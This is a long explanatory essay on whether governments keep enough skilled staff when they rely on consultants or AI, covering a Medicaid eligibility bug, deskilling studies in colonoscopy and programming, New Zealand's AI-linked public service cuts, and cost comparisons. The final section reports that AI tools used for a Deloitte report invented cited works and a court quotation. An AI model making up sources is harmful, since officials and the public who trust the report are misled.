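Software is harder to inspect than a road. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who have worked with American state agencies, describes what happened at an agency that runs Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes.

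The agency had asked its supplier to change the software that decides who qualifies. It could monitor the changes only with a few tests that its staff defined by hand, and relied on supplier reports that nobody had updated in years. Workers using the system began to suspect that a recent change had introduced errors, but they had only anecdotes, which the supplier dismissed. Eventually the researchers, who were studying Medicaid in that state, analysed the data and found a widespread pattern of unusual results that only a bug could explain.

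The workers had kept their skills and were right to suspect a fault. But the agency lacked people who could read the code or query its own data, so it couldn't produce evidence that the supplier had to accept. In 2023, officials discovered such a fault in the Medicaid systems of 29 states and Washington, DC, which were checking eligibility by household when the rules required them to check each person. About 500,000 people, mostly children, temporarily lost their insurance.

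The same article describes an agency that had outsourced its online advertising. The contractor held the data and gave the agency a dashboard. One campaign was named after a method of bidding for advertising space that it didn't use, and only one person at the contractor knew this. When the agency tried to process the data itself, some of its figures were wrong by a factor of 1,000. It then considered buying another product, mainly because the purchase would come with access to an engineer. The Communications of the ACM article describes only a few cases, chosen by people who want governments to hire more technologists, but this one shows how an agency that can't check one supplier's work can come to depend on a second.

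### What a cheaper adviser would change

The highway data suggest that the fee is not the main cost of relying on consultants, so a much cheaper adviser would not solve most of the problem. The extra $70,000 per lane-mile does not include the fee. Even with an AI system drawing up a state's road plans for free, that amount would fall only if the plans got better or the department got better at checking them.

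The plans might well improve if departments delegated them to AI. Some of the complaints in the survey are about consultants' incentives, which may not apply to AI. One official said that consultants have to err on the side of caution in every design, and a contractor said that they earn their costs plus a margin whatever happens. Liscow and colleagues suggest that experience may be so valuable in highway departments partly because new engineers don't know the many requirements and specifications. An AI system with access to those documents could answer their questions immediately. It would be less help with things nobody has written down, such as which stretch of road floods every spring.

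*Fixing America's Self-Inflicted Infrastructure Crisis* (Liscow and Slattery 2025) argues that the solution is skilled public engineers rather than more technology or consultants. Its evidence for engineers is stronger than its evidence against technology. The 50-state cost data come from projects that began in 2018 or 2019, before departments could have used today's AI systems, so the data can't show how well an engineer with such a system would do.

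AI could also make the problem worse by producing work faster than anyone can check it. Suppose an office writes 20 technical documents a month, two of which contain a serious fault, and its experts can check all of them. With AI, the office writes 60. If the fault rate stays the same and the experts can still check only 20, about four faulty documents go out unchecked each month, up from none. Even if AI halves the fault rate, about two still go out unchecked. The extra documents may be worth that risk if faults are easy to fix, but faults in a road plan or eligibility rule usually aren't.

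This risk is probably greater for software, guidance and correspondence than for roads, because a state's budget limits how many miles it can resurface, even if the plans are cheap. In a highway department, the more likely danger is that managers see plans arriving quickly and decide they need fewer engineers. The salary savings would appear in the budget at once, but the higher construction costs would come later and look like the contractors' fault.

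### Could AI do the checking?

AI can check work as well as produce it, which is a good answer to this concern, especially for software. The researchers found the Medicaid fault by analysing data, and an AI system that can read code and run queries might have found it sooner and at little cost. It could also read every line of a road plan, which a busy engineer may not do.

To use an AI checker, the Medicaid agency would have needed access to its data and, ideally, its supplier's code. The advertising agency didn't own its data, and its contractor refused to add the outside researchers to the advertising accounts. The contractor would have refused an AI checker too. Governments would have to secure access in the contract, before they know what they will want to check.

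The checker also needs a rule to check the work against. The Medicaid rules said eligibility depends on the individual, so a system could compare the code with them. But a road plan can follow every written standard and still leave out a drain the site needs. If the AI model that checks the plan is the one that wrote it, or has similar weaknesses, it may miss the same mistakes. These correlated errors would be hard to spot because the plan would appear to have passed an independent check.

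Someone in the department would still have to decide which of the checker's warnings are serious and press the supplier to act on them. That probably takes fewer people than checking everything by hand, but they would have to be good engineers, the kind departments already struggle to keep.

A highway department could find out how much checking AI can do by giving it the original plans for completed projects, without the later records, and asking it to list likely problems. It could compare that list with the change orders that followed and with a list from its own experienced engineers. If the AI system predicted most of the expensive change orders without raising hundreds of false alarms, the department would have a strong case for using it before every tender. The test would need well-organised records of what each project cost and why, but Liscow told Statecraft that even basic data on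 costs and timelines are not easily available.

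## Studies of whether people lose judgement when AI advises them

A government office that uses AI needs people who can judge the system's work, and AI could leave it with too few of them in three ways. Experienced officials may lose skills they stop practising. New officials who learn the job with AI may never acquire those skills. Officials who have the skills may not use them, because the system has already supplied an answer.

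Losing a skill and failing to use it have different remedies. Regular practice without AI might preserve a skill, but it does little for an official who could spot a mistake but doesn't check for one. Most of the evidence comes from doctors and programmers, and very little from officials.

### Losing a skill: endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had grown used to such a system performed when it was off.

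Four Polish centres introduced the system at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others. The team compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

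The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

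With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which is also lower than before the doctors had the AI. The doctors' own detection could have got worse, with the AI making up about half of the loss. Or the later patients could have had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered the rates both with and without the AI.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The five women did only about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for about two-thirds of the total fall. This may be because doctors who find more have more skill to lose. But an unusually high rate over three months is often partly luck, and tends to drop back towards the average anyway. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

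Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills are unlikely to have drifted for unrelated reasons, because such experienced people don't change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, they are unlikely to have lost skill to AI in that time. The team's explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a loss of effort rather than skill, and it might be quick to reverse.

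A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a true fall of about five percentage points.

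Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies got different results because of when they tested the doctors. The Norwegians had stopped using AI, while the Poles were still using it on other days, so any effect may fade once the AI is gone. It may also matter that the AI did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps. If they were paying it little attention, they would not have come to rely on it. Officials who use AI for some tasks but not others are more like the Polish doctors.

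*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and his co-authors have since described their study as hypothesis-generating. It is therefore reasonable to worry that AI causes people to lose established skills, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Never acquiring a skill: programmers and a new library

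The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because it comes from a randomised trial. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

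Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who didn't. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15%. A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The chart beside it shows about 65% without AI, which fits the 15% figure better. Either gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI failed to finish both.

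The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone supervising an AI system most needs. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to differences in practice. In less than an hour, the median programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what was wrong, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Mazzucato and Collington describe the same learning by doing in governments.

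Some people in the AI group learned more than the others. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the group by how they had used the assistant.

| How the programmer used the AI system | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
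| Relied on it repeatedly to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. But the programmers with AI chose how to use it, and the more curious or capable ones may have chosen to ask questions. The trial therefore doesn't show that the others would have learned more if told to do the same, or that officials only need to be taught to ask for explanations.

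The trial also provides little evidence about beginners, because more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. It shows how working programmers pick up one new tool. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what participants retained later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with newer systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, because the user does even less, but they did not test one. They also did not compare AI with human help, and a colleague who handed over finished code might have had the same effect.

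Experiments with office work have found similar results. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance on tasks such as writing a performance review, but the improvement did not persist when they next worked alone. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI, but lost that ability when the AI was taken away. They compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The people in these studies learned nothing lasting, though they lost nothing either, and an employer who saw only the finished work could easily have thought they had gained new skills.

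The same thing happened to the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI and in 39.5% with it. After it was removed, their performance was not significantly different from where they had started. The raw rate in that last phase was 36.3%, but several of the doctors with the lowest rates did very few examinations then, which would raise the overall figure.

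There is some evidence that AI can improve learning. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues, who followed endoscopists for three years and looked at the examinations they did without AI. After the AI was introduced, doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster, while those with low rates showed no significant change. This is weak evidence that the AI helped them learn, because doctors could improve over three years for other reasons.

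### Deferring to the system while still able to judge

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* that research on AI in government should take seriously the biases of people who work with algorithms. In experiments published in 2023, they tested two of these biases with participants in the Netherlands.

In the first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. However, participants could still have deferred too much to both.

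The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for accepting advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

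In the third experiment, Dutch civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that this was because the Netherlands had just been through the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Officials may have been unusually alert to the danger as a result. If so, officials can resist such bias, but it may take a scandal to make them do so.

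The most useful finding for the comparison with consultancies is that people respond similarly to human and algorithmic advice. Officials who accept the advice they already wanted to hear will do so whether it comes from a consultancy or an AI system. AI makes this easier in one respect, because an official can reword the question at no extra cost until the answer suits. A consultancy may also produce the answer its client wants, but somebody has to commission the work.

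These experiments used short predictions, whereas current AI systems produce whole arguments. A fluent argument might persuade people more, or it might give them more to check. One study of general-purpose AI suggests that the effect of advice depends on who receives it. According to Shen and Tamkin, Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya access to business advice from GPT-4, which improved results for owners who had been doing well and worsened them for those who had been doing badly. Perhaps the stronger owners were better at recognising bad advice. That would be discouraging for governments, because the departments with the least expertise have the most reason to seek advice from AI.

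Very few studies of this kind cover policy officials, caseworkers or government analysts. In one survey of other office workers, cited by Shen and Tamkin, people reported putting less mental effort into their work when they used generative AI. But self-reports can't show whether judgement got worse, and spending less effort on routine work is part of the reason to use AI. No published trial seems to have given officials a current AI system for several months and then tested them without it, so everything that follows about officials is an inference from other professions.

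### Why AI reaches work that consultants leave alone

A consultancy usually takes over a project, so the officials who would have run it learn less, but their colleagues carry on as before. An AI system is available for everyone's daily work, including tasks too small to justify a contract, such as summarising letters from the public or drafting a reply to a member of parliament.

Junior officials learn from tasks such as reading consultation responses. An official who reads 400 responses about parking charges finds out which groups object, which objections come from a single campaign, and which come from people who know something the department doesn't. She could get most of these conclusions from a good summary in a minute, but she wouldn't get practice in telling serious objections from loud ones, and in ten years she may have to decide whether a summary is good.

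Managers have a strong incentive to give AI to less experienced staff first. Shen and Tamkin cite research on call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing in which less experienced and lower-skilled workers tended to gain the most from AI. These workers often also have the most left to learn. A department would see their output improve within weeks, but might not notice what they hadn't learned until they were senior.

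Delegating work to AI also differs from hiring consultants in who gains the knowledge. A consultant who runs a programme learns from it, and officials can learn from the consultant, as the director at the Finnish finance ministry did. If an AI system does the work and no official studies the result, nobody may learn from it, which would leave the ministry with no one to hire or learn from later.

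In other ways, AI is less of a threat to learning than a consultancy. The official keeps the file, sees every draft and can ask for an explanation at any time without paying for another day's work. The programmers who asked questions seem to have learned about as much as those who worked alone. Officials are more likely to ask questions if they have time. Shen and Tamkin's participants were told to work fast, as most people in a minister's office are on the afternoon before a debate.

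The atrophy that critics expect from the use of consultancies is therefore likely to appear with AI mainly among newer staff. The evidence for experienced officials is mixed, but a randomised trial shows the effect in people learning something new, through the mechanism the critics describe.

The obvious remedy is to make people work without AI some of the time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. They also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. Government departments could do both, but they might struggle to enforce practice without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second,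 about 25% still did despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens, but few departments would want to record their trainees' screens.

### If the AI system becomes better than the official

All of this assumes that the skill is worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues point out that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, as happened with calculators and autopilots. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

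Checking for misleading answers takes more skill than one might expect, even when the system is much better than the person. Suppose an office decides 1,000 yes-or-no claims. The AI system would get 20 wrong, and an official working alone would get 100 wrong. She should not overrule the system whenever she disagrees with it, because the office would then make 100 mistakes. But her disagreement is a useful warning. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she will disagree with it in 116 cases, including 18 of the 20 it got wrong. A colleague can look at those 116 more carefully.

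If she loses practice and would get 300 claims wrong by herself, she will disagree with the system in 308 cases, which include only 14 of its mistakes. The colleague then has more than twice as many cases to review and finds fewer of the system's mistakes. If she learned the job from the same AI system, the check is even weaker, because she will tend to make the same mistakes and so agree with the system when it is wrong.

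Once an AI system is accurate enough, having officials check every case stops being worthwhile. If the system made only two mistakes in 1,000 cases, the official who gets 100 wrong would still raise about 100 false warnings while trying to catch them. An office might do better to have a small group of people stay in practice and check a sample of cases. That would require far fewer skilled officials than today, though the office would still have to train their successors to do work that the AI system could do better.

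If its AI system goes down, a policy team can usually wait two days for it to come back. An office that pays benefits may not be able to, so it needs enough people who can process urgent cases by hand and have done so recently.

A government also has to know that the system is better than its officials before it lets them lose a skill. Hospitals can test this for polyps, because a laboratory can confirm what the doctor removed. A benefits office can test it by having experts decide a sample of claims again. There may be no such test for policy advice, which is often a credence good. Officials might stop practising because the system's drafts read well, without learning whether its judgement was better than theirs.

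## New Zealand's plan to cut public servants and use AI

In May 2026, New Zealand's government announced that it would employ about 8,700 fewer people in some 40 core agencies by mid-2029 and use AI more. The target is 55,000 full-time posts, 14% fewer than in December 2025. Teachers, doctors, nurses, the police and the armed forces are exempt. The government expects to save NZ$2.4 billion over four years. Ministers want AI embedded "as a basic expectation for all public entities", according to Newstalk ZB's *Budget 2026 PM Christopher Luxon promising job cuts* (2026).

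### The ministers' case

Nicola Willis, the finance minister, and Paul Goldsmith, the minister for the public service and digitising government, gave their reasons in a joint statement, the National Party's *Public service to be overhauled* (2026). They say the public service grew from about 47,000 people in 2017 to more than 65,000 in 2023, nearly three times as fast as the labour force, and that back-office functions grew faster than frontline ones. They plan to merge departments, digitise services and spend the savings on health, education, infrastructure, defence and the police. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, complained of "endlessly duplicated" IT and accounts-payable services, according to RNZ's *Nearly 9000 public sector jobs to go, government agencies to merge* (2026). Removing this duplication could save money even without AI.

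According to RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), which draws on 16 released documents, Sir Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, went further in private. He told Goldsmith that 55,000 should be a minimum cut, so that the government would get the full value of AI. Chief executives would also have to find programmes to stop, which Roche said they had tried before "with very limited success". A firm limit might work better than encouragement had, because a department whose budget grows every year has little reason to redesign its work.

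### What the plan costs

The limit does not seem to come from an estimate of how much work AI could do. Officials were working towards 60,000 posts when Goldsmith told them to think about 55,000 as a starting point. The lower figure is about 1% of the population, the same share as in 2017. Officials replied that it could increase the risks to performance and advised allowing perhaps two more years, until 2031. RNZ found scores of pages on the choice of number but little detailed modelling of how agencies would make the cuts, what the cuts would save or what more AI would cost. The government blanked out most of one document about implementation.

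When the opposition asked in parliament what the AI would cost, Goldsmith said, "I don’t have that exact figure at the moment", RNZ reported. The government has a separate estimate of savings from digital technology, but a manager warns in the Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding advice and modelling underpinning estimated digital cost savings* (2026) that the released modelling may not match the figures in the Cabinet paper.

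The NZ$2.4 billion in savings comes mostly from giving agencies less money. The 2026 Budget saves NZ$424 million, and later cuts to agencies' baselines, the funding they receive each year by default, save another NZ$2 billion (New Zealand Treasury, *Public service transformation*, 2026). Most agencies lose 2% at first, then 5% in each of the next two years if the government is re-elected (AP, *New Zealand’s government plans to cut 14% of public sector jobs*, 2026). Ministers can therefore make the saving whether or not AI does any of the work. If it doesn't, services will become slower or worse, which the Budget does not count.

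The spending figures in the Public Service Commission's *Workforce size* imply average pay of about NZ$103,000. As a rough estimate, removing 8,700 posts at that pay would eventually save about NZ$900 million a year. If agencies cut the posts at an even pace until mid-2029, they would save about NZ$2.2 billion in pay by mid-2030, slightly less than the planned budget cuts. Any spending on AI, redundancy payments or consultants would therefore have to come from other parts of their budgets or from new money.

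The number of existing posts at risk is also larger than the headline figure. The public service had grown to 63,912 by June 2026, and the government had funded about 2,400 new roles that agencies would have to offset. More than 11,000 existing posts might have to be cut, according to Cabinet papers obtained by The Post, a New Zealand newspaper, and summarised in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (Tilo, 2026).

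### The critics' case

In *The push for a smaller public service*, Barbara Allen, Jonathan Boston and Michael Macaulay (2026) call it "far from certain" that fewer jobs and more AI will give taxpayers better value. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, told RNZ that AI works well only "with expert humans around it", which requires investment in training. The Public Service Commission warned ministers that many back-office roles support frontline services indirectly, and that cutting them carelessly could slow the uptake of new technology.

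The Public Service Association (PSA), the public servants' union, says there is no evidence that any country has replaced public servants with AI on this scale. In a poll it commissioned, 53% of New Zealanders rejected the plan to replace some of the staff with AI (PSA's *Poll*, 2026). The poll is not evidence about whether AI can do the work.

The union also blames earlier job cuts at the Ministry of Social Development for errors in which 14,450 people had benefits wrongly cut and 6,270 pensioners missed a winter heating payment. If the union is right, larger cuts could lead to more such errors. But both the figures and the explanation come from the union's own statement (PSA, 2026), and the ministry gained 309 staff in the year to June 2026. Earlier cuts could still have removed people who knew the system, but an independent investigation would have to establish whether they did.

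### Whether consultants would fill the gap

According to the Cabinet papers that Tilo describes, gains from AI could be slow to arrive, and a tight cap might lead agencies to use more contractors and consultants. A National-led government imposed an earlier cap on core staff numbers in 2009, and a Labour-led one removed it in 2018, saying it had made spending on contractors and consultants balloon because agencies could not hire.

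Later figures suggest that explanation is incomplete. Spending on contractors and consultants reached its highest recorded share of the public service's workforce spending, 14.5%, in 2021/22, when there was no cap. The Commission's consistent figures begin only in 2017/18, so they can't show what happened while the cap was in force.

More recently, staff numbers and consultancy spending fell together. Departments cut 4.6% of their staff between December 2023 and June 2025, and their operating spending on contractors and consultants fell from NZ$912 million in 2022/23 to NZ$353 million in 2024/25. Departments probably didn't replace staff with consultants because the government was also pressing agencies to spend less on consultants. In 2025/26 the spending rose by 25%, to NZ$442 million, while staff numbers rose by 2%. The new plan can't have caused much of this, because the financial year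 ended six weeks after the announcement.

So a staff cap doesn't necessarily bring consultants back if ministers also limit consultancy. But the proposed cut is three times as deep as the last one. Agencies will have to stop doing some of their work if they can't hire staff or consultants and the AI systems fall short.

### What has happened since the announcement

In October, the Commission gave chief executives until mid-November to prepare scenarios for 15% staff cuts, so that the next government could decide whether to keep the target. It said it was not asking them to make decisions yet.

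On 11 November, four days after the general election, the Commission proposed shrinking the Government Digital Delivery Agency, which leads the public service's use of digital technology. Permanent posts would fall from 158 to 113 and fixed-term posts from 14 to one, according to union figures in News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026). Since 24 of the permanent posts are vacant, the number of permanent staff might fall by only 21. The agency would also stop running digital services and advise other agencies instead. The proposal does not specify who would run govt.nz, the government's main website.

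This looks like a strange saving for a government that wants agencies to rely on AI. American highway departments seem to save money by keeping good engineers, and a digital agency's engineers could similarly specify and check AI systems. There is a case for reorganising the agency, though, because a review in July found that it had little influence over decisions on funding, design and procurement. The government could fix that by giving it more authority, but an agency that only advises learns less about what goes wrong when a service is running.

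The election left the wider plan and its target in doubt. Final results on 27 November gave the governing coalition 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, so Luxon needs the centrist Opportunity party, which won seven. Until a new government forms, the old one stays on as a caretaker and can't make significant decisions except in an emergency, according to bdnews24's *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026). The Greens have promised to reverse the cuts, but the left-wing parties have only 58 seats. As of 27 November, there was no record of AI having replaced the posts the plan would remove.

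### Cuts ordered from above

Managers in English hospitals hired consultants for their own use, and researchers found no sign that managers lost their jobs as a result. New Zealand's ministers, by contrast, are cutting other people's jobs. They set the budget and the number of staff, then leave chief executives to choose which posts to cut. Managers' interest in keeping their teams together protects jobs much less when they can't refuse the cuts.

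Critics of consultancies expect officials to lose capability gradually, whereas in New Zealand officials would leave on a timetable, and agencies would need AI to take over their work by the time they left. The government says the cuts will fall on back-office roles, including policy analysts, lawyers, finance staff and technology specialists. Some of these people do routine work that AI could take over, but others are best able to tell whether AI has done the work properly.

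Relying on natural attrition spares staff the distress of redundancy, but it makes it harder to keep the right people because agencies don't choose who leaves. A payroll clerk whose work AI could do may stay for ten years, while an analyst who could have checked the AI's work takes a job in Sydney. If agencies also stop recruiting, fewer newcomers will learn the work, and those who do may learn less if they use AI.

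Chief executives still decide which posts to cut, and their own interests may influence them. The Commission's November proposal would add 18 posts to its corporate team, which handles functions such as finance and communications, and shrink the digital agency. The increase may only reflect the merging of support functions. Still, the proposal shows that a target for total staff doesn't ensure an organisation keeps the skills it needs to supervise AI.

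In Britain, *Technology cannot replace trust* (Civil Service World, July 2026) made a similar complaint about an "AI-enabled" restructure of the Department for Business and Trade, arguing that reform should be done with staff rather than to them. This is partly a matter of fairness, but it also matters practically, because staff usually know which parts of a job a written description leaves out and have little reason to explain them to someone planning to remove the job.

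### How much cheaper AI is

Ministers can expect AI to save money partly because its charges are much lower than a consultancy's. For example, a department might want a report, based on published documents, on how other countries regulate short-term holiday lets. Every figure in this comparison is an assumption, chosen to show how the costs add up.

| | Consultancy | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's charge | NZ$40,000 (20 days at NZ$2,000) | NZ$50 (5 million tokens at NZ$10 per million) |
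| Official's time for instructions and checking | NZ$1,350 (15 hours at NZ$90) | NZ$5,400 (60 hours at NZ$90) |
| Total | NZ$41,350 | NZ$5,450 |

Suppliers measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. On these assumptions the consultancy charges 800 times as much as the AI supplier, but its report costs only about eight times as much once the official's time is included. AI remains cheaper unless the official needs more than about 460 hours, or over 11 weeks of full-time work, which only an extremely bad draft would require. AI's advantage would be smaller if the report depended on interviews with foreign regulators, because the official would have to do those too.

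The AI charge may rise or fall. The price per token at a fixed level of capability has fallen steeply, but Gundlach and colleagues (November 2025) and Zhu (August 2026) disagree about how the price per completed task has changed. The two measures can diverge because systems use different numbers of tokens. If a newer system costs a tenth as much per token but uses ten times as many to reason at length and check its own work, the report costs the same as before. Departments may also choose the most capable system available rather than a cheaper one that is as capable as last year's.

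Alexandra Andhov, a law professor at the University of Auckland, expects AI prices to rise. She told RNZ that AI companies are heavily subsidising their current prices to win customers, and that governments will also have to pay continually for licences, upgrades, security and audits. The subsidies resemble the lowballing that Mazzucato describes among consultancies. Andhov gives no estimate of their size in the RNZ article, and competition between suppliers could keep prices down even if the subsidies end.

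The subsidy hardly matters for the holiday-lets report, because a tenfold increase in the AI charge would add only NZ$450, or about 8% of the total. It could matter a great deal across the whole public service. If licences cost NZ$1,000 a year for each of 55,000 officials (another assumption), the bill would be NZ$55 million a year, or about 6% of the eventual saving in pay. At ten times that price, the bill would be NZ$550 million, or about 60% of the saving. By then the government could not easily go back, because the people who used to do the work would have left, and the supplier would know that when it set the price.

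### When price no longer limits use

If a department can get a competent summary of foreign regulations from an AI system for a few thousand dollars, it has no reason to pay a consultancy NZ$40,000 for one. Small agencies could also get analysis they could never afford before. English hospitals bought consultancy without clear gains in efficiency, so spending less on advice would be worthwhile even if the advice got no better.

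But a high price also makes someone ask whether the advice is necessary. To spend NZ$40,000, an official usually has to persuade a budget holder, write down what the department wants and perhaps compare bids. The government also expected public bodies to keep their total operating spending on contractors and consultants to NZ$1.25 billion in 2025/26, and the Public Service Commission had to report that they had exceeded this limit by NZ$53 million. A NZ$50 AI charge would be too small to trigger most of these checks, and an AI licence would presumably fall outside the limit because it is not spending on a contractor or consultant.

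The checks on consultancies are far from perfect. The Finnish finance ministry, for example, split contracts to avoid tenders. But officials requesting reports from AI face no such checks. New Zealand's plan to centralise digital purchasing could restrain how many AI licences the government buys, but not how many reports an official requests once licensed. Ministers are also telling agencies to use AI more, so a chief executive may find it easier to defend too many AI reports than too few.

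This could cancel the saving. If the department in the example responds to the lower price by producing eight reports instead of one, they would cost NZ$43,600 in total, more than the consultancy's single report. The supplier would bill only NZ$400 of that. The rest is the cost of 480 hours of officials' time, which the department pays for through salaries and may never count as part of the reports' cost. With fewer officials, the department would be tempted to save those hours by checking the reports less.

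The extra reports might be worth having, because a department that could once study only one option may now be able to compare eight and reach a better decision. To find out whether they are, it could record, for a sample of AI reports, how long officials spent checking them and whether anyone used them in a decision. It could also require an official to name the decision and the person who will do the checking before starting any report that needs more than a day of staff time. Requiring this for every question would lose the speed that makes AI useful.

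## Deloitte's faulty report for the Australian government

Officials who hire a consultancy expect it to do much of the checking that they would have to do themselves if an AI system wrote the report. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The fee was about A$440,000. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court case. Deloitte had used generative AI to prepare the references.

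Deloitte later apologised, corrected the report and repaid part of its fee. If officials had asked the same AI model for the report themselves, they would have had no consultancy to ask for a correction or a refund.

### What the department checked

Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law show that an assistant director sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems to fix on 1 July, three days before the deadline. Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers. The department had until the end of the next day to send further comments. Nothing in the emails suggests that anyone looked up the cited works, although officials may have made checks that the emails don't record.

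Officials were able to check the report's references. After a newspaper reported the errors, the department went through the references one by one and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Some problems were trivial, such as a wrong year, but the reviewer wrote that other cited works did not exist or that nobody could find them. Assuming five minutes each, checking all 141 footnotes in the report would have taken less than 12 hours.

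The American Medicaid agency had nobody who could read its supplier's code, but the Australian department had people who could check Deloitte's report. It didn't use them until it was too late, probably because it had paid Deloitte for reliable work. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, later wrote that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". This looks more like over-reliance than hollowing out. Officials could come to rely on an AI system in the same way if its earlier answers were usually right.

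Even the later check missed a possible sign of ChatGPT use. The web address in one footnote ended with the name of the department's site, repeated several times with plus signs and numbers in between, which looks like text copied from ChatGPT's link labels. The reviewer marked the reference as accurate because the page it pointed to existed.

### How the errors got in

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report to help the Australian* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Rudge read that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He decided the book was either "hallucinated by AI or the world’s best kept secret". He alerted journalists, and on 22 August the Australian Financial Review put his concerns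 to the department and Deloitte.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance has released. Its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own platform, which runs on OpenAI models including GPT-4o. The team gave the AI a list of sources and some draft citations and asked it to complete them according to a style guide. This was risky because a model that lacks a title or page number can make up a plausible one.

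The team also asked the AI to shorten a summary of a court case about Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The published report attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, but the orders contain neither those sentences nor paragraphs with those numbers. The report also misspelt the judge's name and three times gave the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

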